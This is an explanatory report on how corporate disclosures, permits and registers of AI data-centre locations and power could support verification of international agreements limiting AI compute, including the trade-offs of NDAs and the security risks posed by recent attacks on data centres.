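# Corporate disclosure of data-centre locations and its use in monitoring AI computing under international agreements

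## What an agreement on computing power would have to check

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips. They disclose the location and size of some data centres, either for publicity or because the law requires it, and outsiders learn more from satellite images, permits and sales records. Researchers who design international agreements on AI think this information could also help governments check compliance. If governments promised to limit the largest training runs, or to test powerful models before release, each would want evidence that the others were keeping the agreement. That evidence could come from compute, which means the capacity of AI chips to perform calculations or the amount of calculation done with them. No agreement limiting AI compute is in force. The United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI in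 September 2026, but it has no enforcement or verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

### Chips and the buildings that house them

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Chips working on the same job constantly exchange data, so technicians mount them close together in cabinets called racks. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so operators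 run liquid past the chips and place large chillers or cooling towers outside the building.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of the largest sites, defines an AI data centre as a building or group of nearby buildings that houses AI chips and shares a facility operator or hardware owner. The buildings are generally less than 10 km apart and need not share a network. A campus of eight halls therefore counts as one data centre, which matters when interpreting a count of sites. The chips' owner and user are often different companies. For example, Amazon owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana, and Anthropic uses it.

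Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a single job that many thousands of chips share. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while computing speed per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and wiring them into larger clusters. A single campus may cost less to build than several, needs one set of approvals, and has fewer network links that can fail during a run.

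Serving a finished model to the public, known as inference, also takes a lot of hardware. One copy may run on a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs thousands. More AI compute goes into inference than into training, and Amazon's cloud division once put inference at 90 per cent of its workload. Because users' questions are largely independent of each other, a company can split inference among several sites far more easily than a training run.

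Future training runs may be split across several sites. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for about two years, because sites were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs. It thought this was far from clear, however, since a company might prefer to use spare power in several locations. An agreement could also encourage splitting. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, warns in the *Summary* of its research on verification that monitoring only large data centres would give a cheat a reason to spread a run over many small ones.

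### Four units

The size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that it uses. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A 2024 iPad Pro, at 38 trillion operations per second, would take about 400,000 years to perform that many.

Chips differ so much in speed that a count of them is a poor measure of a site's computing power. The H100-equivalent (H100e) corrects for this by dividing the combined peak speed of a site's chips by the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. A site with 50,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, holds 100,000 H100e. At peak speed, it would complete the computation used to train Grok 4 in 29 days, though no real training run keeps its chips at peak speed throughout. The unit leaves out memory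 and the speed of the links between chips, so two sites with the same H100e may not be equally good at training.

IT power is the electrical power that a site's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 H100s need 25.5 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for switches and other shared equipment, which brings the IT power to about 29 MW.

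Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, so 29 MW of IT power implies a facility of 35 MW at the lower figure and 41 MW at the higher. The PUE that companies ordinarily publish is based on average energy use over a period. It tends to be lower than peak PUE because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09.

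If a press release gives a data centre's facility power and an analyst gives its IT power, the two figures will differ by a fifth or more, so a reader comparing them needs to know which quantity each one is. Both are capacities, and actual consumption averages 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

### The largest sites in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, or 20.4 GW including overheads. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 11 GW. The five sites with the most power also had the most compute, and all five were in the United States.

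| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, while Abilene uses Nvidia's, so a site's compute can't be inferred from the size of its power connection alone.

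Lists like this one go out of date quickly. A slightly older version of Epoch AI's database had 96 sites and 15.1 GW, and ranked New Carlisle first by power because it listed Colossus 2 at 300 MW less. Epoch AI estimates that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for IT power every ten months. Compute grows faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Builders go from empty land to a working site in under two years. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028. If an agreement fixed its list of sites at signature, the list would be badly out of date a year later.

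Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46 per cent of the AI compute deployed worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of its entries are in the United States. Its coverage of China is thinner, and the sites it records there are smaller. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, had about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in early November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

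### Why monitors would count hardware

An agreement about AI is ultimately about models and how people use them. Models are files, and anyone who obtains a copy can easily make another. Training data and published algorithms are also easy to copy; the American government, for example, tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Talent is another input, but nobody has a good measure of it, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track researchers.

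Sastry and colleagues name four properties that set computing hardware apart. It is detectable because a large cluster needs a big building, tens of megawatts and heavy cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut others off from it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines.

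In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered whether monitors should track electricity, algorithms or chips. They preferred chips because electricity has too many other uses and a stored algorithm takes up too little space to find. Their argument concerns intrusion as much as feasibility, since accounting for all large uses of AI chips disturbs far fewer people than accounting for all large uses of power.

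Each of these advantages has a limit. Operators have put ordinary data centres underground, and a state might hide AI chips the same way or inside an industrial plant, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no underground AI supercomputer in 2024. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and as algorithms improve, the same capability takes fewer chips. After a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), thousands of people can run it on hardware too minor for any monitor to list.

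### The checks

Baker and colleagues adapted their account of the task from the framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that verifies nuclear safeguards. It starts from declarations. Organisations that own or use large amounts of AI compute would report confidentially which clusters they have and what they run on them, and in an international agreement a government would answer for the companies on its territory. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips for several months, whether the chips stand in one place or many, so long as one entity controls them. If every declared use complies with the rules, and there are no undeclared uses, then all large-scale use complies. Each half of that sentence splits in two:

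- Declared uses must be what the declaration claims. A company might report that its chips were answering users' questions when they were training a new model.
- Accurately declared uses must also obey the rules. A company might report truthfully that it had released a model, and hope that nobody noticed the missing safety approval.
- Declared sites must have no undeclared large uses. An operator might report three jobs and run four.
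- There must be no undeclared clusters of chips, either inside a known data centre or somewhere else entirely.

A state that meant to cheat would look for the check it was most likely to get past, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation under three of the checks and a 20 per cent chance under the fourth, a careful cheat would have about a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues do not include in this rule of thumb a cheat who combined small violations under several checks, who would face different odds. Even if inspectors could locate every data centre in the world, the agreement would fail if they could not tell what went on inside them.

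A disclosure is what a company tells the public or a regulator about a site, either voluntarily or because domestic law requires it. A declaration is a formal statement of sites, chips or uses that a state makes under an agreement, and that others may check. A company with no legal duty to disclose a site does nothing wrong by keeping quiet about it, but a state that omits the same site from its declaration may already have broken the agreement, regardless of how the chips there are used. A company may publish a site's address and a power figure in megawatts, whereas the declarations in Baker and colleagues' scheme would also cover training code, usage data and model weights, protected by technology that lets a verifier test them without taking them away.

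Published locations help most with the search for undeclared clusters. Other states can compare the list of published sites with a government's declaration, and any site that a company has announced but its government has not declared needs an explanation. Published locations also reduce the number of unexplained buildings. They cannot show that the list is complete, because the sites that matter most for this check are the ones nobody has announced.

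The location and size of a declared site together put an upper bound on the computing that unreported jobs there could use. A site with 100,000 H100e can perform at most 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about three times the total for Grok 4, and its declared jobs and idle time should together be consistent with that limit. The bound is loose when it rests on outside observation alone. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so a site that seems to hold 100,000 H100e could well hold 70,000 or 140,000, even if the type of chip is known. That uncertainty is several times larger than the few thousand chips that already count as large-scale. Only an on-site count or measuring devices attached to the hardware would reduce it enough.

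An address helps inspectors find a site but does almost nothing else to help them check whether a declaration is accurate or whether the declared work obeys the rules. A large site may run many jobs at once for several customers, and Epoch AI often cannot establish who uses a site even when it has measured the buildings well. Baker and colleagues therefore class satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger methods: security features in the chips, devices that monitor the chips, and information from staff and intelligence agencies.

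Addresses also cover only the chips already installed, not those still leaving the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites only at the start of the agreement, because no new chips could reach those sites afterwards. MIRI likewise recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, arguing that many data centres train no AI and that the supply chain is easier to secure because it passes through a few bottlenecks.

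## Why companies announce their data centres and why they keep them secret

Published addresses help monitors only while companies keep publishing them, and no international agreement requires companies to do so. No complete public list of data centres exists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Companies choose which sites to announce, usually for a particular audience, such as investors or local voters, and they tend to publish the facts that audience cares about.

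### Reasons to announce a site

A large data centre costs billions of dollars, so its builders have to tell investors what the money will buy. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene campus in Texas, announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with two investment firms in October 2024. It named the city, put the first phase at about 200 MW and said it had a long-term tenant, which it described only as a Fortune 100 company. The tenant was Oracle, which uses the site to serve OpenAI. In March 2025 Crusoe enlarged the plan to eight buildings and 1.2 GW, and said that each building could run up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200s. A GB200 contains two GPUs, so this could mean 100,000 GPUs per building, or 50,000 if Crusoe was counting individual GPUs. The lower number is more likely, because each building would get about 150 MW, and 100,000 GPUs, at more than 100 kW for a rack of 72, would use about 140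 MW before any cooling.

Cloud customers need to know roughly where their data will be, because distance slows a service down and they want copies in separate buildings. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), therefore publishes a list of 39 regions, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Each region has at least three separate zones, all within 100 km of each other. AWS does not usually disclose how many data centres it runs, and a customer can pay for computing in the United Arab Emirates without learning their addresses.

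Compute also attracts researchers, because more chips let them run more experiments. When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the Hyperion data centre in July 2025, he promised that the company's new AI laboratory would have by far the most compute per researcher. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the site would cover an area almost the size of Manhattan, but Zuckerberg did not say how many chips it would hold.

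Developers also need a power connection, water and planning permission, and angry residents can delay all three. The trade publication Bisnow calls local opposition a primary impediment to new data centres and says technology companies are putting heavy resources into winning communities over. Google's public directory lists its data centres by town or county, and the pages for each place describe local jobs and grants rather than chips. Local governments sometimes disclose details themselves. Officials in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, posted the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the full contract for a $10 billion data centre, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Residents still worried about noise, water and electricity.

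Politicians like to take credit for investment, and companies benefit from their support. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank launched Stargate, their data-centre programme, at the White House beside President Trump in January 2025. In September they announced five more American sites and promised they would create 25,000 jobs. They named the town or county of four, and said only that the fifth was in the Midwest. They gave power totals for groups of sites but no chip counts.

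Elon Musk's posts about Colossus, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, were closer to plain publicity. In July 2024 he wrote that training had begun on 100,000 liquid-cooled H100s and called the cluster the most powerful in the world. In September he added that xAI had built it in 122 days and would soon double its size. He did not mention the power supply, which later became the most disputed aspect of the site because xAI relied partly on gas turbines. The chip count also had a financial use, and xAI repeated it that December when it announced $6 billion of new investment.

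| Disclosure | Place | Power | Chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's directory | Town or county | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Amazon's cloud regions | Region | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Musk on Colossus, 2024 | City | Not given | 100,000, then 200,000 planned | xAI |
| Crusoe on Abilene, 2024–25 | City | 1.2 GW for eight buildings | Up to 50,000 GB200s a building | Withheld at first |
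| Stargate sites, September 2025 | Town or county for four of five | Totals for groups of sites | Not given | OpenAI |

Many of the figures companies announce describe plans. The Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with satellite images of Colossus and of a site in the UAE, and found inconsistencies at both. A company that wants money or attention has a reason to announce a large number early, though one hiding compute from a monitor would prefer a small number. If a company announces more chips than a government later declares, the reason may be that the company exaggerated, not that anyone is cheating.

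None of these companies said it disclosed its data centres to help check compliance with a future agreement, and no other company appears to have said so. Monitors would therefore depend on information that companies publish for other reasons and could stop publishing when those reasons change.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies usually keep a project quiet with nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid the people they negotiate with from revealing what they learn. Eric Bonds, a sociologist, and Viktor Newby, a student, sent records requests to every locality in Virginia with an existing or proposed data centre. They found that 25 of the 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data-centre company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. The figure counts localities, so we cannot infer from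 it what share of projects the agreements cover. Uphaus (2024) reported in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that NDAs around Fredericksburg often conceal the size of the development and its demand for energy and water, and sometimes the company's name.

Companies keep their plans secret partly to keep land prices down. A landowner who learns that Google wants a field is likely to ask more for it, and technology companies make land sellers sign NDAs too, according to an NBC News report summarised by the University of Mary Washington. Secrecy also helps a developer who is bargaining with several counties at once, because a county that cannot see what its neighbour offered may give away more than it needs to. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom-of-information project at the University of Florida, told Michigan Public that developers control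 information to keep that advantage.

Companies also hide their plans from rivals. A competitor who knows when a site will open and how large it will be can guess when its owner will be able to train a bigger model. NDAs only partly prevent this, because AI companies can follow each other's building work on satellite images and buy data on it from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Rental deals are harder to observe because the buildings look the same whoever rents them. A landlord who keeps quiet, as Crusoe did about Oracle, can therefore conceal the tenant for longer than the site. This is one reason Epoch AI often cannot establish who uses the data centres it has measured.

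Wes Cummins, chief executive of Applied Digital, a listed company that builds data centres, told Michigan Public that plans for a new campus can move the share price, and that an NDA protects local officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. He added that he would like to stop using NDAs "because it just feels sneaky to people".

At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed NDAs for a data-centre project in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. Some of the NDAs used the code name "Project Lightning". The board approved the deal in April 2026 after little public discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, officials said that an environmental study had found a negligible impact, and the audience booed when they admitted that they would not release it. The campaigner Noël argues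 in *The Secret Data Center Buildout* that companies deliberately conceal projects until they have their permits and subsidies. By contrast, Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, said that companies would not talk to the state at all without NDAs, and that having them lets the state bring more people into the discussions. West Feliciana's $10 billion project is evidence against her first claim, since the parish president chose not to use NDAs and the developer built there anyway.

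For monitoring, when a company discloses a site matters more than why. Applied Digital signed its first NDAs for Boyce in December 2024, and the public learned of the 300 MW first phase about 17 months later. Residents thought that was too late to stop the project. But the site will open in mid-2027 at the earliest, so a monitor who relied on the public announcement would still have a year's notice.

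Some facts about a site stay secret after its location is public. Google paid $14 million for 312 acres in Botetourt County, Virginia, in 2025, and the regional water authority agreed to supply the site. When a local news outlet asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out the amount of water, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). An analyst could have used that number to estimate the site's cooling, and then used the cooling estimate to estimate its power.

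On 18 March 2026, Microsoft announced that it would stop using NDAs with local governments and terminate existing ones worldwide, according to Virginia Business' *Microsoft vows to end secret data center agreements with local governments*. Microsoft explained in *Putting communities first* that it had used NDAs to protect commercial information, deal with early security concerns and comply with local permitting procedures, and that it was ending them to strengthen public trust. The promise has limits that matter to a monitor, because it does not mention landowners or tenants, and Microsoft will still try to keep detailed designs and security controls out of public records. Several American states have considered banning such NDAs by law.

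### Attacks and threats

Until 2026, people who worried about data-centre security mostly thought of hackers and burglars. In April 2025 Suhas Subramanyam, the congressman for Ashburn in Northern Virginia, warned that the area had become a target because it has the world's densest cluster of data centres. Marx (2025), in *Dateline Ashburn*, reported the warning but judged the immediate risks "far less dramatic": cyberattacks, break-ins and tampering with equipment. The danger was more immediate in the Gulf. As war approached, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *If Compute is the New Oil* that Iran and its allies had attacked refineries and pipelines in earlier conflicts and could attack data centres in the next one.

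On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called it the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon designs each region to survive the loss of one zone, but the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. Several banks and a ride-hailing service reported disruption.

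The threats and attacks continued in April, when Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video that zoomed in on Stargate UAE, the campus that OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi. The Guards had also published a list of 29 technology sites they regarded as targets. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). CNN counted at least five data centres in the region attacked by Iran or the United States, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險*. Amazon's damaged sites were still offline in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). On 30 November, Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) reported a new threat from the head of Iran's Supreme National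 Security Council to attack US-owned data centres if the United States resumed its strikes.

In the United States the threats have come from individuals, and few have led to violence. Police responded to more than 100 calls about data centres in a year, including more than ten bomb threats at building sites, according to a CNN investigation summarised in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. A note at an Amazon site in Manassas, Virginia, claimed that pipe bombs would explode within half an hour; police searched and found none. At Eagle Mountain in Utah, thousands of workers evacuated after someone left a bomb threat in a portable toilet, and the same thing happened a month later, according to World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳*.

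Some people have gone beyond threats. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. In June an explosion damaged a substation that supplies data centres in Mesa, Arizona. Prosecutors have charged a 23-year-old man with arson and other felonies, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026), which reports no motive. The Soufan Center, a security research group, collected a year of posts from X and Reddit and found that most of the violent threats concerned infrastructure rather than people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*. American police and intelligence agencies have warned in leaked reports that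 worse is to come. Critics quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* say such reports are unreliable and treat ordinary protest as a step towards violence.

### Would secrecy protect the sites?

The case against publishing locations is that it would help attackers, and even a small attack can do a lot of damage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that an attacker need not reach the chips, because disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Thick concrete, underground halls and air defences are expensive, and may fail against a long campaign of cheap drones. Brookings is most concerned about sites abroad, where a host government may promise not to seize the chips or read the data but cannot guarantee that nobody will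 bomb the building. A published list would save attackers the work of finding targets, and nobody could withdraw it if relations worsened.

The same Brookings paper, however, describes data centres as "costly to conceal". The Gulf war is the best test so far of whether withholding locations helps, and it appears to have helped little. Amazon published only the names of its regions, yet Iran hit three of its sites on the first day of the attacks. The Guards' video of Stargate UAE displayed the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Anyone can buy satellite images for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and they usually show the substations, generators and chillers that Brookings identifies as weak points.

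This reply works best for very large sites and for attackers with a government's resources. A 20 MW data centre in an ordinary industrial building is much harder to pick out from above, so an attacker would learn something new from its address. Lone attackers may also lack the skill to search for targets. But the people who left the notes at Manassas and Eagle Mountain had been on the building sites, so they would have learned nothing from a published directory.

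Publishing a data centre's tenants and workloads may be more dangerous than publishing its address, because an attacker can use them to choose which site to hit. The Guards said that they attacked the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment. Iran's spokesman in the April video threatened companies with American shareholders, and stock-market filings already show which companies have them.

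### Visible sites and stability between rivals

Some strategists think that exposed data centres could make rival powers safer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power fears that a rival will use AI to gain overwhelming superiority, or will lose control of it. Each can also sabotage the rival's project, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. If both sides know this, neither expects a bid for dominance to succeed, so both have a reason to hold back. The paper recommends building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and using inspections to show that a project is keeping within its declared limits.

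Under this theory, a state that hid its largest sites would weaken the deterrent and might alarm its rivals into attacking early. The theory supports telling rival governments where the sites are, which can be done without telling the public. It would also do little to reassure the companies, because the deterrent would depend on their buildings being open to attack.

Critics doubt that the mechanism would work. In RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned both the comparison with nuclear deterrence and the assumption that sabotage could reliably stop a rival's programme. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argued that governments would struggle to judge how close a rival was to a breakthrough, since buildings and chips reveal little about better algorithms. If he is right, a list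 of sites could make both sides overconfident in their estimates of each other's progress.

States that expect attacks on visible data centres will also tend to build ones that are harder to monitor. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that after Iran named Stargate UAE as a target, the UAE began to replace its plan for a single campus of ten square miles with a network of smaller sites across the country. The designers are considering underground halls and have proposed putting the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Stan relays a Reuters report that relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether the new plan had final approval. If the UAE builds the network, satellite images will show less and inspectors will have more places to visit.

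An agreement could try to weaken that incentive by pairing its list of sites with a promise not to attack them. India and Pakistan made such a promise about their nuclear installations in 1988, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. But such a promise would protect sites only from the states that made it. An agreement between the United States and China, for example, would not have bound Iran, which attacked American-owned buildings in the UAE and Bahrain.

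### The public, a regulator or a treaty body

The security objection applies differently depending on who receives the data.

| Audience | What it gains | What disclosure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A check on companies and governments that needs no official access | The sites to every attacker and rival, permanently |
| A regulator, in confidence | Chip counts, tenants and uses that companies would never publish | Trade secrets, if the regulator leaks them or a court orders their release |
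| A treaty body | Lists from several states in one form, with a right to question them | The sites to rival governments, which have the most capable spies and weapons |

Publishing a list of data centres lets anyone check it, which confidential reporting does not. A resident can point out a building that a company has left off, and a foreign analyst can compare the list with satellite images without revealing what a spy agency knows. For a large site visible from above, publishing the town and approximate power adds little danger, while publishing the tenant or floor plan adds more and helps the public less.

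A regulator can demand the details that Crusoe and Amazon withheld, and can punish a company for getting them wrong, but other governments gain little from this. China, for example, could not see what American companies had told the Commerce Department, and would have no particular reason to believe the department's summary. Confidential reports are useful to another state only if someone it trusts can check them.

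A treaty body could do that checking, but a company might fear it more than either of the other audiences, because its members would include the governments most able to steal a model or destroy a site. Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers test sensitive material without taking it away, which would reduce the risk of theft but would not hide a building. How much a declaration exposes depends on the site. China can already see a gigawatt campus in Texas, so declaring it would reveal almost nothing. If the UAE declared a data centre inside a mountain, it would give up the secrecy that was part of its reason for building there, and the treaty body would learn of a site it might never have found.

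## What laws and permits make companies reveal

A company needs permission from several public bodies to build and run a large data centre, and its applications often contain facts that its press releases leave out. Officials collect these facts to limit pollution or plan the power supply. They rarely ask about chips, so analysts have to work out a site's computing power from its generators, cooling and cost.

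### The documents

The table covers the United States, where most of the largest known sites are. Practice varies between states and counties, so the table shows what is usual.

| Document | Who files it, and with whom | What it can show | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | The owner, with a state or local air regulator | Number and size of generators and gas turbines | Usually anyone |
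| Building permit | The developer, with the city or county | Size, layout and number of buildings | Usually anyone |
| Water permit or supply contract | The developer, with a regulator or water utility | Volume of water or cooling capacity | Varies; officials may black out volumes |
| Grid-connection request | The developer, with the local electricity company | Peak demand and the date the site needs it | The electricity company and grid operator |
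| Tax agreement | The developer, with a local government or state tax office | Promised investment, land and schedule | Usually anyone |
| Securities filing | Companies with publicly traded shares, with the financial regulator | Spending, leases and large customers | Anyone |

Air permits are especially useful because nearly every data centre has backup diesel generators, which pollute when they run. Epoch AI finds that permit applications often include blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. Many local governments post permits in online databases, which Epoch AI searches partly with AI tools. A public tracker described in UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* uses air permits from California and Virginia, planning registers in Ireland, and county land ownership records. The recorded owner may be a shell company, which Tom's Guide's *States are starting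 to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers* mentions as a method of concealment, along with NDAs and code names.

A monitor could learn more from a grid-connection request than from most permits, because the developer has to say how much power it wants and when. But electricity companies generally keep these requests confidential, so the public mostly sees regional totals. PJM, which runs the grid in Pennsylvania and all or part of twelve other states, forecast in 2025 that summer peak demand would grow by 74 GW by 2045, mainly because of data centres. That forecast appears in the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), which also gives a reason to distrust such totals. Most of the data centres proposed in the state were speculative and had no identified user. Developers had reportedly proposed more than 100, but the environment department had received permit applications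 for only 20.

Tax agreements show how much a company plans to invest in a site. Epoch AI used one to research Crusoe's Goodnight data centre. Its rule of thumb for converting investment into power is that each gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on buildings, land and utility works. At those rates, a promise to invest $10 billion implies about 260 MW if it includes the computers. If the tenant buys the computers separately, the same promise implies about 830 MW, so an analyst who misreads what the investment covers will be wrong by a factor of about three.

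Securities filings are most informative about companies that do little except build data centres. American listed companies publish quarterly and annual accounts and generally have four working days to report a major new contract, while private companies file much less. A listed landlord such as Applied Digital therefore has to tell investors about its biggest leases, although it may black out sensitive terms. Amazon's accounts seldom discuss a single site, because each is a small part of its total spending.

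### From a permit to megawatts

A permit document for Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, lists the capacity of a building's cooling towers as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons a minute per cooling-tower ton, and each ton can remove 4,396 watts of heat. The towers therefore have a capacity of 48,160 tons, enough to remove about 212 MW of heat.

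Cooling capacity usually lies between a site's IT power and its total power, because lights and power supplies give off heat as well as the computers. If Google's peak PUE is 1.2, as Epoch AI assumes, the building's IT power should be between 176 and 212 MW. An analyst can get this narrow range from one number in a public document, but cannot tell from it whether Google has filled the building, or whether the machines inside are AI chips or ordinary servers.

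Backup generators give a rougher estimate of a data centre's IT power. Suppose an air permit allows 100 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, or 250 MW in total. If the owner wants enough backup to run everything during a power cut, the facility can draw no more than 250 MW, and its IT power is at most 208 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. The true figure would be lower if some generators were spares.

That upper limit fails if the owner backs up only part of the site. If the generators covered only half the load, the same permit would fit a 500 MW facility with 417 MW of IT power. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centres. This is probably because a training run can stop during a power cut and resume from a saved copy, whereas a bank's servers have to keep running. Generator counts are therefore becoming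 less reliable for the sites that matter most to a monitor, and the error makes those sites look smaller than they are.

A site that makes its own electricity with gas turbines needs an air permit for them. The turbines may be its main supply, its backup, or a temporary supply until the grid connection is ready. An analyst may therefore count the same load twice by adding the turbines to the diesel generators, or miss power the site takes from the grid by counting only the turbines.

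### The American plan to register clusters

The closest precedent for a register of AI compute is an American scheme that began in 2023 and lasted 15 months. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A state might declare much the same facts under an international agreement.

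Under the order's initial definition, a cluster was large if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 101,000 in 16-bit arithmetic, where the chip is half as fast. The order did not specify which to use, so the 100,000 H100s that Musk announced at Colossus in 2024 were either about double the threshold or 1 per cent short of it. A treaty with a similar threshold would have to specify the arithmetic. The choice matters less for the five largest sites in late 2026, which each had 15 to 29 times the 8-bit threshold.

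The department sent a compulsory survey to AI developers in January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal raised the network-speed threshold for reporting to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting simply by spreading a cluster over neighbouring buildings.

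Companies would have emailed the department every quarter about clusters they were acquiring or planned to acquire within six months, and answered its questions within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The department thought zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters and models. It estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if all 15 reported. Registering the largest clusters would therefore have been little work for companies of this size.

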